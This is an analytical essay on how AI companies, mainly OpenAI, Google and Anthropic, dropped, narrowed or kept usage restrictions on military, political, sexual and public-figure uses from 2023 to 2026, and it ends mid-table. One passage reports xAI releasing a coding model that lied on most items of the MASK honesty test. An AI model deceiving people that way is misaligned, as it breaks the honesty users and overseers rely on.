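# AI usage restrictions dropped or relaxed between 2023 and 2025, and how they differ from those that held

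## What a usage restriction is and how it can be loosened

A usage restriction is a rule, set by an AI company, a contract or a law, that forbids a use an AI system is capable of. For example, a chatbot that can write advertising copy can also write campaign propaganda, and an image generator that can draw anyone can draw a president in handcuffs. Most large companies that sell such general-purpose systems publish a usage policy, which lists the uses they forbid to customers.

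Between 2023 and 2025 several of these companies loosened their rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, deleted its ban on military use, eased its rules on images of public figures and announced that it would allow sexual content for adults. Google withdrew a pledge on weapons and surveillance. Companies kept other rules even though they lost customers by doing so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept its limits on weapons and surveillance, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to stop using its services, according to The Guardian's *OpenAI to work with Pentagon after Anthropic dropped by Trump* (2026).

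These are a few of many rules. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had 69, and the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, had six. All 30 developers prohibited unlawful content and 26 explicitly prohibited misinformation, but only nine prohibited political content such as campaigning and only seven mentioned weapons. More than 40 of the 127 restrictions concern things that may be illegal anyway, such as fraud or malware. The rules that companies have loosened since 2023 mostly prohibited lawful uses. Companies had adopted these rules by choice, and many of their competitors never did.

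### Four places where a restriction can sit

A company can write a restriction into its public principles, a statement of what it will and will not do that customers do not sign. It can also put the restriction in its usage policy, which binds customers because it is part of the terms of service or licence, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. A contract with a single customer can forbid or allow more than the policy does. Developers can also build the restriction into the product by training the model to decline certain requests and by adding filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them.

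OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish usage restrictions from other safeguards. OpenAI's national security principles, published in July 2026, list contractual usage restrictions, model behavior specifications and customer oversight as separate safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also separates the rules for users from the real-time safeguards that block outputs.

A change to a company's principles, usage policy or product need not carry over to the other two. In April 2024 Google's principles still contained its pledge on weapons, but Google was not among the seven developers whose usage policies, by Klyman's count, explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Google had limited its own projects without writing a matching rule for its customers. A product can also allow what its policy bans. In January 2024 the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to generate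 personalized campaign ads in about five minutes, although OpenAI's policy explicitly banned them. By contrast, OpenAI's limit on pictures of real people at that time was built into the product. The company said that DALL-E, its image generator, would decline such requests, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI knows its tech might get misused in major elections* reported.

A company's usage policy matters least where a contract sets the terms. Some government customers obtain an "any lawful use" term, which lets them use an AI system for everything the law allows, regardless of the company's usage policy. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the US Department of War contains similar wording ("for all lawful purposes"). OpenAI also set three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. It argued that this approach protects better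 than that of other laboratories, which it said had relied mainly on usage policies for such work. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had put its principles on surveillance and the use of force into the agreement and would also build technical safeguards. A reader of OpenAI's usage policy alone would learn little about what the department may do.

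### Six ways to loosen a rule

The examples below concern an invented company whose usage policy forbids debt collectors to use its chatbot.

- Deletion: the company removes the wording and puts nothing of the same scope in its place. The line about debt collectors is simply missing from the next version. A restriction that goes this way counts as dropped.
- Narrowing: the company replaces the restriction with one that forbids fewer uses. Collectors may now use the chatbot for anything except threatening letters.
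- Exception by approval: the ban stays in the text, but the company can lift it for customers it chooses. Two large banks get written permission and everyone else keeps the ban.
- A switch from ban to opt-out: the use becomes allowed until the person affected objects. The chatbot will write to any debtor who has not filled in a form asking it not to.
- Non-enforcement: the ban stays and the company does not act on it. Collectors send thousands of letters and none of them loses an account.
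- A relaxation announced but never carried out: the chief executive promises collectors access by spring, and in summer the chatbot still turns them away.

Some edits are hard to classify. A company can delete a broad ban but keep a narrower one that stood beside it, which is a deletion if one reads the old text as two rules and a narrowing if one reads it as a single rule. Non-enforcement is the hardest kind of loosening to detect because no document records it, and outsiders learn of it only when someone tries the forbidden use.

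### The persistence claim and its opposite

The persistence claim is that some restrictions on AI last even though they make it less useful. Its opponents hold that every restriction is eventually loosened under usefulness pressure, which is the push to allow what a restriction forbids because customers want it.

The first claim depends on the words "even though". Many bans survive because few people want them lifted, and those don't support either side. Here, a restriction has held only if it stayed in force, in text and in practice, while reducing the company's revenue or the usefulness of its products. Defenders of the opposing claim can respond to every surviving rule with "not yet", and as of December 2026 the oldest cases go back less than four years, so too little time has passed to prove them wrong. We can still ask whether the restrictions that fell differ from those that held in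 some way that would explain the outcomes.

Answering that question requires looking at the restrictions that were dropped as well as those that lasted. Suppose nine out of ten restrictions that lasted had outside backing, which is anything beyond the company's own will that makes a restriction harder to drop, such as a law, liability, investors or people who can object. This would be evidence that outside backing protects restrictions only if it were less common among those that were dropped. If nine out of ten of those had it too, there would be no such evidence.

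The comparison still cannot show what share of all restrictions survives, because it covers only the cases that reporters or campaigners noticed. They noticed these cases because the subject was war, sex, elections or famous people.

### The main cases by date

| Date | Company | What happened | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2023 | OpenAI | Merges its use-case and content policies into one text | Starting text |
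| March 2023 | OpenAI | Limits its ban on political campaigning to the uses it considers riskiest | Narrowing |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Removes "military and warfare" from its usage policy and keeps a ban on weapons | Deletion or narrowing |
| February 2025 | Google | Withdraws its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Deletion |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Allows images of public figures unless the person objects | Ban to opt-out |
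| October 2025 | OpenAI | Announces sexual content for adults in ChatGPT | Announced relaxation |
| 29 October 2025 | OpenAI | Issues a policy that bars national security use without its approval | Exception by approval |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Keeps its limits on weapons and surveillance and loses US government business | Held |
| 12 November 2026 | Anthropic | Ends its blanket ban on personalized vote targeting | Narrowing |
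| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI | Adds a general clause on case-by-case exceptions | Exception by approval |

The only clear relaxation in 2023 concerned politics. The 15 February version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) listed "Political campaigning or lobbying" as a disallowed use, without qualification. The following month, a New York Times reporter asked the company what campaigns could and could not do. *A Campaign Aide Didn’t Write That Email. A.I. Did* (Goldmacher, 2023) reports that Kim Malfacini of OpenAI's trust and safety team answered that campaigns could use the tools and that the company was trying to stop "scaled use". OpenAI then reworded the rule to prohibit "generating high volumes of campaign materials". *AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads* (2023), which reports an analysis by The Washington Post, also describes the March rules as loosening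 a full ban to limits on the riskiest uses, including messages aimed at particular groups of voters.

The February text already contained the general ban, although Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* presented the March rules as "now" banning products for campaigning and lobbying. There was also confusion within OpenAI's own documents. In *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on the company's forum, a user wrote that the separate policy on sharing and publication still excluded content about political campaigns. The corresponding list in OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* now names adult content, spam and hateful content, but no longer includes political campaigns.

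OpenAI's enforcement was uneven, and it acted on a company's press release before it acted on individual users' requests. In May 2023 it told FiscalNote, a company that sells data to lobbyists, that it could not advertise ChatGPT for politics, and FiscalNote edited its press release. Yet in August the Post found that ChatGPT would still write targeted campaign messages almost instantly, as it had for months.

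The wording later widened again. The policy that the Mozilla Foundation quoted in January 2024 disallowed campaigning in general, "including" targeted material, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) list political campaigning without qualification. But *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, an OpenAI help page from 2026, defined political campaigning as the generation or distribution of scaled campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. So the policy's wording is about as broad as it was in February 2023, but the rule in effect is probably close to the narrower one Malfacini described later that year.

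For the other cases, the starting point is policy wording from 2023. The February 2023 policy also banned "Adult content, adult industries, and dating apps" outright, and a later version, in force until January 2024, listed "military and warfare" among the activities with a high risk of physical harm. The first change was the edit of 10 January 2024.

### How outsiders detect a change

A company's own changelog, the dated list of edits at the foot of a policy, is the easiest record to consult but the least informative. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to 2021, but it has no entry between 15 February 2023 and 10 January 2024, so it omits the March 2023 change to the rules on campaigning. The January 2024 entry describes an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and does not mention the military. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban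 on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) identified the removal of the military ban by comparing the old and new wording.

Company announcements give more detail but need the same caution. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the year's edits as clarifications and the political ones as "refocusing" the elections section. Rijo (2026) says more bluntly in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that, as a result, campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting.

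Anyone can use archived copies to compare versions of a policy. Anthropic links each version of its policy to the previous one. A third party's website preserves OpenAI's February 2023 text, and the October 2025 text exists as a printout made nine days after it took effect. Two dated copies show what changed but not why, and they don't always show the day it changed.

Terms trackers, services that save policies at intervals and flag differences, do part of this work, but they can miss real changes and report false ones. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), a memo for the tracker Open Terms Archive, summarizes the edit of 10 January 2024. It covers the new rules for custom chatbots and describes the general prohibitions as existing restrictions in new words, but does not mention the deleted military ban. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated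 entry from July 2026, logs a change to OpenAI's policy and then notes that the two versions are identical.

None of these methods covers private contracts. A weapons maker whose work would break a published policy may have negotiated terms that permit it. Klyman points out in a shorter version of the same study that the developer and its client would then know what is allowed, while regulators and the public would rely on the published list. Enforcement is nearly as opaque, since only three of ten leading developers disclosed in 2023 how they enforced their policies. OpenAI's November 2026 clause allows exceptions for specific partners under written terms and does not commit the company to publishing them. A company can therefore lift a ban for particular customers while every archived copy of its policy shows the ban unchanged.

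## Four explanations of why some restrictions fell and others held

There are four main explanations of why companies loosened some rules and kept others. Customers may have wanted the forbidden use so much that the rule became too expensive to keep. The company may have found a better way to write the rule. The government may have become a customer and wanted the rule gone. Finally, there may have been nobody outside the company who could punish it for removing the rule. More than one explanation can apply to the same rule, so each needs a prediction that could turn out wrong.

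### Usefulness pressure

On this view, a company drops a rule once keeping it hurts the company more than dropping it would. Its proponents have mostly written about safety frameworks, documents in which an AI company promises to add protections, or to stop, if its models become dangerous enough. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, a group that tracks such documents, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) that "when safety commitments conflict with shipping a model, the commitments seem to give way." In August 2025, for example, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

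The argument does not assume bad intentions. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that cut into returns. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, concluded in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

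Unlike a usage restriction, a promise to pause can stop a company from building its next model, so it may cost far more than turning away one group of customers. In the same month that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it kept its limits on weapons and surveillance and lost its US government business. An explanation based on pressure has to account for both decisions.

An inequality makes the view more exact. A company keeps a rule while

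B < pL + R + S

B is the benefit the company gives up by keeping the rule, p is the chance of a penalty for dropping it, and L is the size of that penalty. R is the value of the reputation the company would lose, and S is the cost of resistance from its own staff, such as resignations. B, L, R and S are in dollars a year.

The invented company's usage policy bars debt collectors from its chatbot. Collectors would pay it $30 million a year. Its lawyers estimate a 5% chance of a $200 million penalty, so pL is $10 million. The company puts the damage to its reputation at $15 million and the staff trouble at $10 million. The right-hand side is $35 million, more than the $30 million in revenue, so the company keeps the rule.

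If the collectors' offers rise to $50 million, the company drops the rule. It might also drop the rule at the original $30 million if a competitor lets collectors in and nobody complains. If R then falls to $5 million, the right-hand side is $25 million, which is less than the offer. But if a new law raises the chance of a penalty to 25%, pL becomes $50 million and the total becomes $75 million, so the company keeps the rule even if offered $50 million.

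Some penalties are too small to make much difference. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, caps penalties at $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

The inequality's weakness is that it fits any outcome. If a company drops a rule, we can say that B had grown too large, and if it keeps the rule, we can say that R or S was larger than we thought. Outsiders cannot observe R or S directly, and the company may never have calculated them. The inequality explains something only if someone estimates its terms before the company decides. They could roughly estimate B from the value of advertised contracts, L from the maximum fine, and S from the number of signatures on staff petitions.

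At Google, S seems to have shrunk. In 2018, thousands of its workers signed a letter against a Pentagon contract, and the company did not renew the contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee says that years later he asked senior people at Google and elsewhere to defend the company's commitment against autonomous weapons, and nearly all declined.

The claim that every restriction eventually falls needs a time limit. If each rule had a one-in-five chance of falling in any given year, almost all would fall in the end, but 51% would still be in place after three years and 11% after ten.

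A testable version of this explanation is that if customers openly offer a company at least 1% of its revenue for a lawful use that it forbids, and no legal penalty stands in the way, the company will drop or narrow the rule within two years. The two figures are arbitrary, but a supporter of this view has to choose some. A company that kept its rule unchanged for more than two years despite such an offer would be a counterexample.

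### Better rules

The companies usually say they have improved their rules. Jang (2025), then OpenAI's head of model behavior, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was "shifting from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach". On this view, the early bans were broad because the companies did not yet know how people would use their systems, and a broad ban seemed safe.

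The best argument for it is that a blunt ban also stops good uses, and few people notice the loss. Klyman warns that strict enforcement can limit beneficial uses and keep researchers out. He cites a finding that none of seven major developers fully exempted research, so a person who tests a model for dangerous flaws could lose their account. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, welcomed OpenAI's change for another reason. He felt OpenAI was pushing San Francisco's values on the whole world when it was the only company with models worth spending time with.

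A company would probably give this explanation whatever its real motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* points out that competitors such as xAI had fewer restrictions on images, which may have pressured OpenAI to relax its own. Jang's account could still be true, since a company can improve a rule and also welcome the extra customers.

The wording of the new rule is better evidence than the announcement. If the company was making the rule more precise, the new text should still forbid the harm the old one was meant to prevent, and the company should also tighten its rules where new harm appears. Anthropic's update of November 2026 fits this pattern because it ended the blanket ban on personalized vote targeting and also banned fake websites built to influence AI answers. The explanation fails for any rule that a company deletes without replacing it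 with one that covers the same harm. It also fails if serious, documented harm follows a loosening and the company doesn't tighten the rule again.

### Government

Google withdrew its pledge on weapons and surveillance "just weeks into the Trump presidency", according to the headline of Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies for the Pentagon, told Tiku and De Vynck in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that "it makes sense that Google has updated its policy to reflect the new reality". By "new reality" he meant AI's growing importance to the US military and the military's closer ties with technology companies.

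Government pressure should be kept separate from usefulness pressure, although government could be treated as one more large customer. One reason is that a government may object to a rule even if the rule blocks nothing it wants to do. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the risk that a supplier could change what a military can do by revising its policies, updating its model or withdrawing its service. An official who worries about this will want the company to give up its say over military use, however mild its current rules are.

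The other reason is that a government can punish a company for keeping a rule, while a private customer can only buy elsewhere. Trump's order against Anthropic covered the whole government, and the Pentagon treated the company as a supply-chain risk. In that case, B includes sales that had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance, and perhaps sales to other firms that want to stay on good terms with Washington.

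If this explanation is right, companies should loosen rules on military and surveillance uses soon after government agencies start to want those uses. They should not loosen rules on sexual content or pictures of celebrities at the same time. They should also restore some of the old limits if a later government wants them. Evidence that companies loosened rules no agency cared about just as often and in the same years would count against the explanation.

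This explanation can't depend on Trump being president, because OpenAI deleted its military ban in January 2024, a year before he returned to office. The Pentagon was already interested in AI by then. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, called it a key part of the department's approach since "Day 1", as The Intercept reported. The explanation therefore has to rest on what agencies wanted to buy. It can cover only some of the cases, because it does little to explain those involving adult content or images of public figures.

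### Outside backing

The fourth explanation is that outside backing, such as a law or the threat of a lawsuit, kept the surviving rules in place. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, was helping to refine the idea of voluntary safety frameworks and expected good ones to reduce risk a great deal, but he did not think they were a substitute for regulation. Andrew King, who studies business and the environment, takes a similar view of other industries in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writing that effective programs "use the coercive power of nongovernmental organizations or the threat of governmental regulation".

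In 2026 OpenAI itself called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Those requirements would not necessarily protect any particular restriction on use.

China is the clearest example of a country whose laws support usage restrictions. Guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including attempts to subvert state power. Klyman found that the policies of Baidu and DeepSeek draw directly on these rules. Neither company can safely drop the bans based on them, even if many customers ask. In contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose their usage policies to regulators and business customers, but it does not require them to enforce the policies or to ban anything in particular.

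Outside backing for a restriction can be political or reputational as well as legal. By Klyman's count, five more developers explicitly banned misinformation than explicitly banned content that harms or sexually abuses children. He suggests that some companies may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The count supports this less strongly than it seems to, because every policy bans unlawful content, which includes child sexual abuse material whether or not the policy names it.

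Like the inequality, this explanation can be stretched to fit almost any outcome, because we can nearly always find someone afterward who would have objected to removing a rule that survived. To avoid this, we should count only those who backed a rule before the company decided whether to keep it. If the explanation is right, then among rules under similar pressure from customers, those with a backer should last longer, and a rule should become more likely to fall once its backer gives up or loses power. If the rules that fell had backers just as often as the rules that lasted, the explanation is wrong.

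### Two studies of promises without penalties

Researchers had studied what happens to unenforced promises long before AI usage policies existed. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical trade association launched in 1989, after the industry's reputation had collapsed, partly because of the accident at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions targets. Members assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

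King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that US factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Then they checked whether members of the programme improved faster than other firms.

Members polluted more than comparable firms to begin with and improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly change. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, so that test relied on little data.

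A before-and-after comparison gives a similar result. From 1990, the annual rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points outside the programme, but by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox warn that members may have reported their emissions more accurately than other firms, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster than non-members.

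Later studies of the same programme complicate the picture:

- Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.
- Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that participation reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A different method gave a much smaller reduction, of 0.66 per 100 plants.
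- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, looked at what happened after the association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. They found no discernible effect on emissions.

The result on accidents shows that an unenforced promise can work. One possible reason is that an accident damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company already has a motive to prevent it, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. The result on certification fits poorly with the outside-backing view, at least if an inspector counts as backing. Inspectors may need the support of someone with the power to act on their findings. King and Lenox contrast the chemical programme with one in the US nuclear industry, whose association twice passed its own assessments to the government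 regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

These findings apply only partly to usage restrictions. The chemical association kept its codes throughout, and the studies measured whether the codes changed members' behavior, so they are evidence about non-enforcement but not about which rules a company will delete. The incentives also differ. Chemical firms shared a bad reputation, and each could leave the others to repair it, whereas a usage policy belongs to a single company, which is more likely to be blamed if it drops a rule. But outsiders could check the chemical firms' emissions in a public register, and nothing similar exists for the uses of AI.

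In the second study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 AI companies that had signed eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores, and accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all the items independently and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

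The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for that commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its body. The reported company scores fit the lower figure.

A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise but published nothing. The study also has no comparison group of companies that made no promises, so it cannot show what the commitments changed. Only one of the 30 indicators, whether a company reports "domains of inappropriate use", closely concerns usage restrictions. Every company except Apple passed it, which shows only that nearly all of them had published a list of forbidden uses. A company could shorten its list and still pass, and OpenAI got the highest overall score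 for a period in which it had deleted its ban on military use.

### Where the explanations part

The four explanations agree about many cases, so the useful evidence is on the points where they disagree.

| | Usefulness pressure | Better rules | Government | Outside backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed or narrowed? | Either, depending on what customers want | Narrowed, with the harmful uses still banned | Loosened as far as government work requires | Removed if nobody outside would punish it |
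| Who pushed? | Customers and competitors | The company's own policy staff | Officials and agencies | Anyone, as long as nobody strong enough pushed back |
| What could reverse it? | Weaker demand or a higher cost of staying loose | Evidence of harm | A government with other priorities | A new law, lawsuit or investor demand |
| Is law what counts? | Only if the expected penalty is large | No, the actual harm counts | Less than what the government wants to buy | Often, but other backers can do the same work |

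The form of a change is the easiest of these to establish, but it seldom shows on its own why the company made the change. A company might narrow a rule because it has thought carefully about harm, or because a large customer disliked exactly the part it removed. The order of events helps to distinguish these reasons. If the customer's request came first and nobody had complained that the old rule blocked harmless uses, the better-rules explanation looks weak.

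Outsiders have a harder time finding out who pushed for a change, because sales talks and meetings with officials are private and the company's public account is often all they have. Reversals are more informative because each explanation implies a different trigger for them. If a company tightens a rule soon after a scandal while demand stays high, usefulness pressure alone cannot explain the change. But a scandal can bring both evidence of harm and the threat of a lawsuit, so it also matters what the company knew and when it acted.

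A rule may have lost its legal backing between the time a company wrote it and the time the company dropped it, so we need to check whether the law was still in force when the rule was dropped. The US government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally undid the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, as Wang and colleagues point out.

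## Removed or narrowed: OpenAI's ban on military use

Between January 2024 and November 2026 OpenAI rewrote its rules on military work three times. Until 10 January 2024 its usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The next version barred users from harming themselves or others with the service, and its examples included "develop or use weapons". It no longer mentioned the military, but its weapons rule now covered use as well as development.

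The OpenAI policy that took effect on 29 October 2025 has two separate bans. One covers "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The other covers "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". In the version that took effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI added law enforcement to the second ban and left the first unchanged. A new general clause allows case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions" but does not list them, so OpenAI may also be able to lift the weapons ban for a partner it approves.

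OpenAI became more open about these edits over time. It made the first without an announcement. It had posted the second by 3 October 2025, almost four weeks before it took effect. It gave 30 days' notice of the third and mentioned the approval requirements for national security work in the changelog entry.

### Three uses under each version

Suppose three customers come to OpenAI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wants a tool that finds and repairs security holes in software. An army wants a chatbot to draft its logistics documents. A military command wants a model to choose targets for air strikes.

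| Use | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 | From 29 October 2025 | From 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-defence tool for DARPA | Forbidden, if the ban covers all military work | Allowed | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Logistics documents for an army | Forbidden, if the ban covers all military work | Allowed | Needs approval; forbidden if they order weapons | Needs approval; weapons orders also need an exception |
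| Choosing targets | Forbidden | Forbidden, if this counts as using a weapon | Forbidden, if this counts as using a weapon; otherwise needs approval | Needs approval, and an exception if this counts as using a weapon |

The doubt in the first column arises because the old rule listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. The rule could have treated all military work as high-risk, which would have forbidden even writing packing lists for the army, or it could have banned only work that actually carried the risk, which would have allowed a tool that repairs software. The Intercept took the broader view, that the ban would rule out any official use by the Defense Department. OpenAI seems to have read the rule the same way, since it said that the edit made it possible to discuss such work.

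Since October 2025, the weapons clause in OpenAI's usage policies has covered procurement, so an army with OpenAI's approval could use ChatGPT to order blankets but not artillery shells.

Target selection is the hardest of the three to classify, because a model that ranks buildings by military value does not itself fire a weapon. In January 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the policy disallowed any use of its technology to use weapons or injure others, "including by the military". Most readers would probably take that to include choosing targets. The 2025 and 2026 texts also forbid automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review, but a military command would comply if an officer reviewed each strike.

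### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

OpenAI first said it made the January 2024 edit for clarity. Felix said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary users could now build their own chatbots. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security uses that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA. That collaboration had begun while the ban was still in the policy. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) links it to a DARPA announcement from 2023.

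Critics thought the new wording was vaguer and left more room for military work. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, pointed out that much of what armies do is lawful, so a rule based on flexibility and legal compliance excludes little of it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the wording raised questions about enforcement. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected a rule about "weapons" alone to let OpenAI support the systems used with them, such as command and control. Felix declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use.

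The old ban was clearer, but it may have had little effect. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and by the time of the edit US military personnel already seemed to be using custom ChatGPT bots for paperwork. TechRadar, citing Wired's reporting from unnamed sources, says the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. If so, either the ban did not cover Microsoft's customers or nobody enforced it against them.

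OpenAI could have accommodated the DARPA project by adding one sentence that permitted defensive cybersecurity. Deleting the whole ban on military use also permitted logistics, planning and intelligence analysis, and the only reason the company gave for that broader change was readability.

### From drone defence to "warfighting"

In October 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was quietly pitching its products to the US military. That week OpenAI had hired Dane Stuckey as chief information security officer from Palantir, a data company with many military contracts.

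OpenAI's first weapons-related partnership followed on 4 December 2024, less than 11 months after the edit. Anduril, a defence contractor, would combine its hardware and software with OpenAI's models to protect people from drones. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the companies planned to train the models on Anduril's data about drone threats so that the system could "detect, assess and respond" to attacks in real time. The press release, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), also lists "legacy manned platforms" (aircraft with people in them) among the threats.

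The usage policy in force at the time forbade customers to develop weapons or destroy property and, in the wording that Felix quoted, made no exception for defence. A system that shoots down aircraft is a weapon and destroys property. OpenAI could reply that its models only help operators recognise and assess a threat, while Anduril's equipment does the shooting. That is close to the distinction Suchman had expected, and it shows how much military work a ban on weapons can still allow.

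In June 2025 the Defense Department, since renamed the Department of War, awarded OpenAI a contract that it valued at $200 million. The department's notice describes prototypes for national security problems in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI (2025) said the $200 million was a ceiling and described the project differently, mentioning health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. It also said every use had to comply with its usage policies. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that those policies prohibited developing or using weapons (*‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025).

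The sums committed were small. The department committed just under $2 million at signing, and the ceiling was only about 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI then claimed. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, shows that by the end of March 2026 the contract's end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, but the commitment had grown by only one dollar. It also lists $3.5 million from US Cyber Command in October 2025 for training on an AI platform. These records may omit classified work, but the $5.5 million they show is about 0.06% of OpenAI's claimed annual revenue, far below the 1% that the previous section used as a test of usefulness pressure. If OpenAI gave up its ban for money, it was therefore money it expected to receive later.

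A lawsuit forced the government to release contract papers that give more detail. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), OpenAI and three competitors agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or military decision making. They also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, exchange briefings and take part in simulated exercises. The contracts list intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as areas in which to refine the models. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, said the papers cast doubt on the limits the companies claim to have set. The papers do not establish whether OpenAI helped to build a weapon, because an autonomous system can be a supply truck as well as an armed drone, and the government blacked out its descriptions of later products.

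Ordinary office use also grew. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with three million users. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August, after months of security tests. By November OpenAI was also supplying NATO with its most advanced cybersecurity AI, according to Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026).

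### The 2026 agreement with the Department of War

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, the same week Anthropic refused similar terms. Altman told staff that afternoon that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a layered set of technical controls (Fortune, 2026). He later called the deal "definitely rushed".

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the company's three limits and quotes part of the contract, but the two do not match exactly. For example, the first limit in the table below is absolute as announced but conditional in the contract.

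| Limit as OpenAI announced it | Contract wording of February 2026 |
|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons systems | No independent directing of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No high-stakes decisions that require a human decision-maker's approval under the same rules |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with the surveillance laws and directives the contract names |

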